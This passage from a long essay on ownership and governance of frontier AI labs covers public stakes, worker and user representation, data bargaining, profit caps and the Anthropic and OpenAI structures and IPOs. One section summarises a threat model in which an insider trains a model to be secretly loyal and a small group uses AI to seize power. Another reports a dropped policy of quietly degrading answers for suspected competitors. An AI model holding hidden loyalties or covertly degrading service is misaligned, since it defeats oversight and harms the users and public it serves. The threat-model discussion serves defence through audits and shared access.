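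Cost would also be a problem. OpenAI's computing plans alone average about $171 billion a year through 2030, while the government's whole research budget is about $200 billion. A public lab could train fewer models, but then it might fall behind private or Chinese labs. If Anthropic failed, the government would also have to decide what to do about its long-term computing contracts. Bankruptcy could cancel or reduce many of them, leaving suppliers and lenders with the losses.

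Investors have not rejected either company so far, and both raised money in November at higher valuations. Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote their proposal for a crash that may not happen, so it is less useful for deciding what to do with labs that succeed.

### People outside the United States

Bernie Sanders justifies his bill by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* he concludes that the wealth must "benefit humanity". But his fund would pay only people in America. If it shared its $350 billion a year equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. That $43 would matter far more to someone in a very poor country than to most Americans.

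The comparison with oil is also weaker here. Alaska and Norway pay their own people from oil under their own land and seabed. AI companies trained their models on writing from all over the world, and they sell to customers in most of it. The American government can tax their shares because the companies are American, which has little to do with who contributed the knowledge.

Other governments can seek their own stakes, but mostly in smaller companies. Kalash cites reports that India might take a small share of Sarvam AI, an Indian developer that has received public support. Norway's fund owns more than 1% of both Nvidia and Microsoft because Norway had the money to buy the shares. Countries without such savings would depend on American voters to send some of the dividend abroad. A tenth of the payments from Sanders's fund would be $35 billion a year, about half of what the United States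 spent on foreign aid in 2023, before the government cut that aid sharply.

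## The case for widening who decides

A person can own part of an AI company and still be harmed by what it does. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares in the IPO paid $8,300. If the shares doubled in value but they lost a $50,000-a-year job to AI, the gain would cover two months of lost pay. Supporters of wider control think that people in this position need a say in what labs build and release, and that dividends are a poor substitute.

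The votes that come with the shares give public shareholders little say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the prospectus's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" they vote on, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes. But if most of the seven founders can't agree, the votes from their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's.

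Giving shareholders stronger votes wouldn't satisfy these critics either. Someone with 10,000 shares would have a hundred times as much say as someone with 100, and people who couldn't afford shares would have none. So most proposals for wider control give people rights because they work for a lab, use its products, supplied its training data or live with the consequences.

### The danger of a few people controlling AI

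In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe the most worrying scenario, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the group could act without their consent.

This could happen in several ways. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An insider at a lab might train a model to be secretly loyal to her, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a lab's executives might keep their best system to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy before anyone else had anything comparable.

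The argument depends on AI being able to run much of an army or a government, and on nobody else having a similar system to resist with. Competition between labs gives some protection while they are only months apart, but it would give much less if one lab's AI began to improve itself quickly.

Voting may also not help. An elected director could sit on a lab's board for years without noticing a model's secret loyalty, because finding one takes technical skill and access to the model. Davidson and colleagues mostly recommend other measures, such as rules against AI helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several separate groups. Their argument supports letting outsiders inspect a lab at least as strongly as it supports letting them elect its directors.

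In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also worries about more ordinary decisions. He describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly make its AI's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", and he thinks the company's real mistake was to assume that the decision belonged to it.

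Konwinski wants public and charitable money to pay for a research commons, where scientists could work on very capable models without joining a lab. This would let more people build AI and find its faults, but it wouldn't give them power over the labs. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, so the labs would probably still make the decisions about the most powerful systems.

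### Who would gain which rights

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation working on public participation in technology, wrote a list of options for frontier labs in 2024. The table combines ideas from the project's *Shared Code* with a plan for people whose work trains the models, taken from RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026).

| Who gains a right | The right | How they would use it |
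|---|---|---|
| Employees | Extra votes per share, or worker committees with a say over management | Elect directors, or take part in decisions that executives now make alone |
| Users and members of the public | A council, perhaps with a seat on the board | Discuss contentious questions and send proposals to the board |
| Experts in a relevant field | A place on an evaluation jury | Score how serious a model's test results are and judge whether it has crossed a line |
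| An outside organisation with a stated purpose | A "golden share" | Block specific violations of the company's mission |
| People whose work trains the models | Joint bargaining, and equity in the models | Negotiate with labs, with an arbitrator if talks fail |

A company could set up most of these bodies and then ignore them. The golden share is harder to ignore because its holder could stop a decision, but someone would have to write down in advance which decisions it covered.

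### Votes for employees

Employees often learn about a problem before anyone outside does, which is one reason to give them voting power. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the example of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. If all other shares carry one vote, employees who own just over 9% of a company this way have a majority. But founders usually count as employees, so these shares can also strengthen founders' control.

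The Collective Intelligence Project admits that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest, especially when a few of them stand to become very rich. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they already had. After the board fired Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the staff held valuable equity, and that Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for his return. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that had explained very little. Either way, they helped overrule directors whose job was to put the mission before profit.

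Employees have also acted against their company's financial interests. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Because the workers had won a policy change but no lasting right, Google was free to drop that promise, and it did so in 2025.

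Anthropic has given its staff a formal role through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, employees can choose whether to back the founders but can't outvote them.

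### What happened on German boards

In most companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, German law gives workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the company's managers. In larger companies, workers usually get half the seats, but the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties.

A common fear is that worker directors would discourage investment. If workers can demand more of the profits after the owners have paid for a factory, the owners may decide not to build it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, tested this using a change in the law. From August 1994, newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the board seats, while older ones still did. The researchers compared companies founded just before and just after the change, and used a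 type of company the change didn't affect to account for differences due only to age.

The companies with worker directors invested more. They had more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their work. They did not pay higher wages, and their profitability did not clearly change. In a wider review, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer found that most effects of worker representation were zero or small and positive. They suggest this is partly because the laws give workers little real authority.

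The German evidence does little to support the fear that worker directors would stop a lab from investing, but it also gives no reason to expect that they would change the lab's direction. People who worry about the AI race may not welcome more investment.

Worker directors don't necessarily protect outsiders either. Workers held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony named two more directors, while the company was fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The board may not have known about it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to uncover the cheating by measuring what the cars emitted on the road, which was closer to auditing the company than to having a vote on its board.

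### Votes and councils for users

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on some changes to its rules and promised to obey the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%. The company treated the result as advisory and abolished the votes.

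A council avoids the turnout problem because it needs only a few dozen people, who can take time to learn the subject. The Collective Intelligence Project imagines a changing group of experts and members of the public, perhaps with AI tools to gather opinions from many more people. One seat on a seven-member board like Anthropic's would rarely decide a vote, but its holder would see the board's papers and could argue before decisions were final.

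Meta's Oversight Board gives a panel of outside experts control over a narrow set of the company's decisions. It can order Meta to remove or restore particular posts, but its advice on general policy isn't binding. Meta didn't need the board's approval when it announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme.

A lab could give outsiders a formal say without giving up any decision. In Belgium's German-speaking community, assemblies of residents chosen by lot have made recommendations to the regional parliament since 2019. The parliament can reject a recommendation but has to explain why. A lab could adopt the same rule, although explaining its rejections might embarrass it.

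### A public vote on the rules for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write rules for an AI model. Anthropic was already training Claude with a "constitution", a list of written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then learns from the improved versions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth, Liane Lovitt and colleagues, describes the exercise. Siddarth, one of the experiment's designers, is also an advocate of the approach and co-wrote *Shared Code*.

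About 1,000 American adults took part, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. They used Polis, a website where people vote for or against short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The software divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups liked. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 99% and 40% scores about 0.40. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree most.

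The researchers merged similar statements, rewrote them as principles, and trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two sets overlapped by about half. The public's put more emphasis on impartial answers and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test.

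Anthropic used the model for research and did not release it as a product, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3, about being understanding of and accessible to disabled people. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge answers from its models, compared their views with its own written rules, and adopted some of the changes they seemed to want.

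In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written by its own staff with comments from outsiders. By the end of November 2026, no frontier lab was publicly known to have given a panel of citizens a binding vote on how its models behave.

### Bargaining over training data

People whose writing and pictures train AI models have a different kind of claim, because the labs needed their work. RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that designs new forms of ownership and voting, starts from a memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021. Its unnamed author suggested treating a trained model as a sort of company, with shares owned by the people who supplied the data. Amodei wrote in the margin that this might eventually happen, but not without "a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

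No AI company has built such a scheme. The memo became public in a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion in cash, or about $3,000 a book, but no shares or votes were included.

RadicalxChange thinks no lab can afford to hand out equity while its competitors train on the same material for free. The people who contribute that material can't easily force the labs to pay, because competition law may treat independent sellers who bargain together as a cartel. RadicalxChange wants Congress to exempt them, as it exempted farmers' cooperatives in 1922. A group of illustrators could then negotiate with a lab together, and an arbitrator would impose terms if the talks failed. The Trump administration has recommended a similar exemption for rights holders.

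The groups would also need a way to divide the money. Working out what each book or photograph added to a model would usually cost more than the contribution is worth. RadicalxChange cites a cheaper method from Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez. Labs know how much of each kind of data they used, so the payment can be split roughly in those proportions. They also measure how performance improves with more data, which helps to decide how large the payment should be. Suppose contributors won 10% of a model's $10 billion profit, and fiction made up 5% of the data. Novelists would together get $50 million, or $500 each if there were 100,000 of them.

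Giving shares to the people whose online writing trained the models would give them money, but it would give them influence only if the shares carried votes or they could withhold future work. Hollywood writers withheld their work in 2023, and after a 148-day strike they won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was generated by AI. People who write online have less leverage, because a lab already has most of what they wrote in the past, while studios constantly need new scripts.

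RadicalxChange also discusses a more radical design in which a public trust would own the most capable models and license approved companies to run them. Each operator would name a price for its licence, pay a regular fee based on that price, and have to sell the licence to any approved rival that offered that price. With a 5% fee, an operator that valued its licence at $100 billion would pay $5 billion a year. It could save $3 billion a year by naming a price of $40 billion, but a rival could then buy the licence for that amount. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, though only the state could buy.

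Elected governments could limit what operators did with the models, but within those limits the licence would tend to go to whoever could make the most money from it. RadicalxChange acknowledges that this may be exactly what the public wants to restrain.

### The case for leaving founders in charge

Anthropic's prospectus argues the opposite, calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times reported. They understand the technology and have worked together for years. A majority of the seven must agree on how to use their special share, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone.

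The company points to revenue it has given up. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Shareholders with real power might have objected to both decisions. But a company that earns most of its money from other products might skip image generators anyway, and if the company had decided differently in either case, nobody outside it could have overruled it.

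Founders with secure control may also run better businesses. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2025. Over their first three years, shares in companies with more than one share class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while shares in those with a single class fell behind by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, which may explain part of the gap. And the figures measure only shareholders' returns, which can be high even if a company harms other people. Meta's shareholders did very well under Zuckerberg, but in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over child safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years.

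Anthropic's founders can each give away up to 98% of their shares without losing their say in how the company is run. They have pledged to give away 80%, which should give them less reason to put profit first but would leave their power over the company unchanged. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and ordinary shareholders will have more influence. But according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, which makes it slow to replace them.

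Bodies that represent many people decide more slowly than founders do. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum followed in May 2018. Anthropic replaces most of the models it earns money from in about six months. A public body would be of little use if it had to approve each model, but it could set general rules in advance, such as which abilities a model must not have at release, and leave urgent decisions to managers.

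Outsiders are also easier to influence than they may look. A lab would probably pay for its own council and choose what information the council received. Participants in the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay worried that even a public that owned part of AI might stop objecting to how companies used the technology.

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten people and about 63% with a thousand. This is a strong reason not to show an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities to a large assembly, but a much weaker reason to exclude a jury of twelve people who have passed security checks. Secrecy would also help an insider who wanted to hide a model's true loyalty.

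## Whether investors refuse or discount unusual structures

Investors who dislike a company's structure can refuse to buy its shares or offer less for them. A refusal could leave a lab unable to train its next model, while a lower price means it has to sell more shares to raise the same sum. Investors may object to weak voting rights, which stop them from replacing bad managers, or to a limit on profits, which costs them money even if the managers do everything right. OpenAI's investors were subject to both restrictions after 2019. By the end of 2025 they had got rid of the limit on profits, but a nonprofit still controlled the company.

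### How the capped profit worked

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had donors but no investors. The donors gave $137 million in cash, and Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses each provided at least $50 million in credits and discounts.

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new for-profit company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn up to a limited multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after $1 billion in returns. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

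The nonprofit's board also controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI printed this warning in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only directors without a financial interest could vote on matters where the mission and investors' returns might conflict, including payouts.

Investors accepted these terms. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation were among those who put in just over $100 million, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not part of the round with the 100-times cap. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the caps to fall as the investment became less risky. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post collecting public information about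 the caps, notes that Altman described them as "single digits now" in 2021.

The same post cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 10 times the investment would reach about 62 times by 2035. If the reports were right, OpenAI was already loosening its limits on profit before it proposed to abolish them.

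How much a cap costs an investor depends on how likely the largest successes are. Suppose someone invests $100 million in a lab, with a 70% chance of losing everything, a 25% chance of tripling the money and a 5% chance of multiplying it by 40. The table compares the average payout under different terms, including a gift of 5% of the company's shares to the public.

| Terms | Average payout | Reduction |
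|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $275 million | None |
| Cap of 100 times | $275 million | None |
| Gift of 5% of the company | $261 million | 5% |
| Cap of 10 times | $125 million | 55% |

The 100-times cap costs this investor nothing because no outcome reaches it. To make the 10-times cap equally attractive, the lab would have to sell its shares at a third of the ordinary price. The investor would then make nine times their money in the middle outcome instead of three. So a cap may add almost nothing to the cost of raising money if it is loose, but can make it extremely expensive if it is tight. These figures leave out votes, because losing them costs an investor money only if managers misuse their freedom.

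### Money with conditions attached

By 2025 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, most of it while the caps were in force. But when OpenAI began to raise money from a wider group of investors, those investors asked for a change.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports that the investors gave it two years to become an ordinary for-profit business, and that their money would turn into debt if it didn't. A company has to repay its lenders before its shareholders receive anything, but lenders get no part of a large success. The investors were willing to fund OpenAI under its old structure, as long as they would be owed their money back if that structure didn't change.

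That December, OpenAI published its plan to turn the for-profit company into a PBC with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares in return. OpenAI said investors needed more conventional terms, and complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing it. Investors had reason to dislike the nonprofit's control, since its board had fired Altman a year earlier without warning them. But the plan would have removed both the caps and the nonprofit's control, so it is unclear from OpenAI's statement which one investors minded more.

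In March 2025 OpenAI announced that its next round would be much larger, raising up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI abandons plan to become for-profit company* (2025) reported that SoftBank made the change to a for-profit company a condition of its $30 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to get the full amount. SoftBank said the total could otherwise fall to $20 billion.

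This comes closest to measuring what the old structure cost OpenAI. Investors were prepared to halve the round but not to cancel it, and the remaining $20 billion would still have been three times what OpenAI raised in October. But losing half of every round would have been a serious problem for a company planning to spend hundreds of billions.

### What investors accepted in 2025

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its December plan to end the nonprofit's control but still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services broadly available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions (OpenAI, 2025). *Sam Altman Tries Bending the World to OpenAI's Will* (Dotan, 2025) reports that he said a PBC without profit caps would accomplish the same goals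 as the earlier plan. Raising that money was one of the goals, so Altman evidently thought OpenAI could do it with the nonprofit in charge.

In *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) suspected that investors had the most to celebrate, because the 100-times cap on their returns was removed. The change could be enormously valuable to them and a correspondingly large loss for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that, in the possible futures where OpenAI makes money, most of it comes from profits above $1 trillion.

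Altman gave a different reason for ending the caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. The argument is slightly odd, because if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, a cap on them should rarely apply and investors should not mind it much. They would mind if they still hoped for a dominant winner, or if another lab offered a similar investment with no cap.

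Microsoft had not yet agreed to the May plan, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how the nonprofit would keep control. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that the nonprofit could keep control by holding most of the ordinary shares, but only for a while, because each new share sale would reduce its percentage. A special class of shares with the right to elect most of the board would keep it in control for longer.

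In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that exchanged its old profit interests for ordinary shares, after 18 months of negotiation with investors and the two attorneys general, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. Investors got shares with no limit on returns. In exchange, they accepted that a foundation with only 26% of the shares would have the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also approve or reject safety and security decisions and stop the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*.

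OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to nearly $500 billion in share sales that October, when investors already knew that the nonprofit would stay in control. It reached $852 billion in a 2026 round that raised $122 billion. This is good evidence that investors will give a lab very large sums without being able to choose its directors. It is also consistent with investors caring much more about profits than votes, although OpenAI's rapid growth could have raised its valuation under either structure.

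Investors may also have doubted that the foundation would use its power. The board that fired Altman had full legal control but couldn't keep him out. Investors who remembered this might see little risk in a foundation's right to block a profitable product, and so might not ask for a lower price. If the foundation did block one, later investors might become more demanding.

In its most recent round, in November 2026, OpenAI raised half of what it had reportedly hoped for, at a lower valuation than it wanted. Reuters had described its governance as an additional concern for investors considering an IPO, according to Outlook Business. But OpenAI was also burning far more cash than it had forecast, which would have worried investors whatever its structure. Stock market investors haven't yet had to judge that structure. OpenAI had been due to list in 2026, but Altman said it delayed the IPO to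 address safety concerns, Business Today reported.

### Anthropic's and SpaceX's listings

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, so its IPO mainly tested how investors felt about a public mission and weak voting rights. In June, Axios suggested that its PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) gave its governance a score of 8.0, partly because it was simpler than OpenAI's, but said the prospectus could lower the score to 5.5 or raise it to 8.5. They did not yet know that the founders would get control through a special class of shares and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its powers.

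Anthropic's unusual structure did not deter buyers. The company first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. By the end of the first day of investor meetings, on 10 November, orders were about twice the shares available. Five days later they were close to seven times the shares available, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*. Anthropic then raised the price to $83 and the offering to 980 million shares, bringing in $81.3 billion.

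The banks managing the sale also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price, which raised the IPO to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of that (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to business partners added $26 billion, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. Orders eventually exceeded $615 billion, and more than half of the nearly 1,200 firms that bid got no shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*.

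SpaceX had held its IPO five months earlier, with Musk in control.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Value of the company at that price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Raised, including the banks' option | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Orders from small investors | More than $100 billion | $115 billion to $120 billion |
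| Change in price on the first day | Up 19% | Up 17% |
| Who controls the general shareholder vote | Musk | The seven founders |
| Limit on investors' profits | None | None |

SpaceX's first trades were only 11% above its offer price, compared with 34% for Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Institutions such as pension funds and asset managers also ordered more than twice as much Anthropic stock as they had SpaceX stock.

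SpaceX's buyers had to trust one man, who had a clear interest in profits because he was by far the largest shareholder. Anthropic's buyers ordered more shares, even though they had to trust seven founders and a group of trustees with no shares, in a company that says it may put its mission before profit. This is strong evidence against the idea that stock market investors refuse to buy into a lab they cannot control. It is almost no evidence about whether they would accept a cap, because neither company asked its shareholders to accept one.

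Anthropic's private sale looks like an even more direct test. The seven buyers, which included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid $83 for Class N shares, the same price the public paid for Class A shares with a vote. Taken literally, the equal prices mean the vote was worth nothing.

But there are several reasons not to take it literally. Class N shares become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and even then the founders can outvote all Class A holders combined. The buyers also had other business with Anthropic. Five of the seven sell it chips or computing capacity, and $12.5 billion of the $26 billion replaced financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google paid $10 billion for shares, and the amount Anthropic could request from it later fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

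Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are in a similar position. Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the sale and Google 13.4%, all without ordinary votes. Their contracts protect their interests in other ways, such as by setting conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their money. A pension fund has no such contract, so its willingness to buy is more informative than Google's.

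### What research says about weak votes

Companies have long sold shares with weak voting rights, and the practice is becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of American IPOs had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg. Shares of technology companies with this structure have done well after listing, but we can't tell from this whether buyers originally paid less for them. High returns could even mean that the shares were too cheap at first.

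Economists can estimate what a vote is worth when a company has two listed classes of shares that differ only in their votes. In *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?* (1995), Luigi Zingales found that in American companies with two classes, the shares with more votes sold for about 10% more on average than those with fewer.

The gap can be much smaller when the founders already have a majority of the votes. In 2014 Google gave its shareholders a new class of non-voting shares, which traded over the following year for a little over 1% less than its shares with one vote each. To settle a lawsuit, Google had promised to compensate holders of the new shares if the gap reached 1%, and it paid them about $522 million.

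These comparisons miss part of the cost, because if founders with secure control waste money, every share loses value, including those with votes. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick tried to measure this wider effect in *Extreme Governance* (2010), a study of American companies with two classes of shares. They found that companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger part of the profits, and less when insiders held a larger part of the votes. When they adjusted for the possibility that certain kinds of company choose this structure, the estimates were similar but less certain.

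After Anthropic's founders give away the shares they have pledged, they will own less than 2% of the equity but still hold a majority of the votes. Gompers and colleagues' findings suggest that this would lower the company's value, because the founders would lose little of their own money from a bad business decision. Giving away their shares could therefore make the structure less attractive to investors, though the study did not cover founders who gave up their wealth to make their mission more credible.

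The discount may also take years to appear. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies with one and two classes of shares in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*. Those with two classes were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but on average this premium became a discount several years later. Investors may trust a founder who has just built a successful company and worry more once the business has changed. An IPO can't show whether investors will discount Anthropic's shares later.

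### Why a successful IPO does not measure a discount

Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares would have sold for with ordinary votes and no trust. If they would have sold for $90, investors discounted the structure by about 8%, and the IPO could still have attracted seven times the orders it needed at $83. More people want to buy at a lower price, and investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more than they want.

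The uncertainty about Anthropic's value was far larger than any likely discount for its governance. New Constructs, a research firm, said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, while other estimates before the IPO reached $2 trillion or more, according to Freedom Bunker. When investors disagree this much about a company's future profits, a 5% or 10% governance discount could easily go unnoticed.

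The timing also helped. American IPOs raised a record $258 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly. Its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). The shares rose on their first day even though the wider market fell by more than 2%, as Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day* reported. Buyers may have disliked the structure but accepted it for the growth. They might be much less willing to accept it from a lab that was growing more slowly or had to sell shares during a slump.

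The rise in the share price after the IPO doesn't show whether investors discounted Anthropic's structure either. American IPOs have long gained nearly a fifth on their first day on average, because banks tend to price them cautiously. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the shares Anthropic had sold were worth $15.6 billion more than it received for them. By the next day the price had dropped to $88.91, reducing the difference to $6.5 billion. A 5% discount on the whole sale would be a little less than $5 billion, so it would be hard to distinguish from the price changes in two days of ordinary trading.

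There is also no frontier lab with ordinary governance to compare Anthropic with. A foundation controls OpenAI, while SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are controlled by their founders and have large businesses besides AI. If investors discount all these companies because shareholders' votes are weak, comparing them won't reveal the discount.

Even a substantial discount might dilute a lab's owners only slightly. Suppose Anthropic's structure lowered its share price by 5%. With an ordinary structure, it could have raised the same $91.6 billion by selling about 55 million fewer shares, or 0.4% of those outstanding. At a 20% discount, the difference would be about 220 million shares, still less than 2% of the company. Existing owners' shares would also be worth less, and a lab that raised this much every year would incur the extra dilution each time. But Anthropic could afford a discount of this size,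 whereas OpenAI in 2025 stood to lose half of a $40 billion round.

### What a gift of shares costs

A lab can create new shares and give them away without spending the money it needs for computing. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, close to the $79.4 billion it expected from the IPO before the banks used their option. Paying $75 billion in cash would use up almost all the money from the sale, but giving away new shares would leave the company with the same data centres, customers and bank balance as before.

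The existing shareholders pay for the gift through dilution. If the company's total value stays at $1.5 trillion and the recipients own 5% of it, each existing share is worth 5% less, or $78.85 instead of $83. The lab then has two ways to deal with the lower price:

- It can sell the same 956 million new shares and receive about $75.4 billion, which is $4 billion less.
- It can sell about 50 million more shares and still receive $79.4 billion. Those extra shares come to about 0.3% of the company, counting employees' options and unissued shares.

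So a $75 billion gift reduces what the lab can raise in this sale by at most $4 billion. Nearly all of the rest comes from the wealth of founders, employees and earlier investors. They may object very strongly, but their loss does not leave the lab short of computing power.

Anthropic has already done something like this. Its public benefit subsidiary holds shares worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, and buyers knew about them before placing their orders. Presumably they either accepted a slightly smaller stake or paid slightly less per share. But Anthropic owns the subsidiary, and investors might react differently to a gift of shares that the company no longer controlled, especially if those shares carried votes.

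A gift of shares takes the same percentage of investors' returns whatever the outcome. An investor hoping to make 40 times their money would make 38 times after a 5% gift, but only 10 times if returns were capped at 10 times. If OpenAI's investors objected mainly to losing the largest possible gains, they had much less reason to object to a modest gift of shares. But if the company became enormously profitable, the public would get far less from the gift than from a tight cap.

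### When a gift still makes it harder to raise money

Some owners care about the total percentage they give up, whatever they get for it. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders had insisted on keeping at least 90% of the company. Without a gift, they could have sold 10% and raised $150 billion. After giving away 5%, they could have sold only another 5%, for $75 billion, so the gift would have reduced the money the lab could raise by the full value of the shares given away.

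Founders often set limits like this because they fear losing control. Anthropic's founders have less to fear, because new shares can't dilute their special share. A founder whose votes depend on ordinary shares would lose some power each time they gave shares away, but could avoid this by giving away non-voting shares. Secure control can therefore make it easier for a lab to share its profits, though people who want a say in its decisions won't see this as much of a concession.

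Recipients can cause a different problem by selling quickly. If a charity or public fund sold all $75 billion in one year, it would compete for buyers with the lab's own share sales, and the price would probably fall. Selling 5% of the gift each year would put only $3.75 billion of shares on the market, which would hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size. The lab could write such a limit into the gift, but the people the gift was meant to help would wait longer for most of the money.

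Buyers may also worry that the lab will give away more shares later. A single 5% gift lowers the value of their shares by 5%. Another 5% gift every year for ten years would reduce their stake by 40%, so buyers who expect this will want a much lower price now. Politicians or employees could add to this worry by treating one gift as proof that the lab can afford more.

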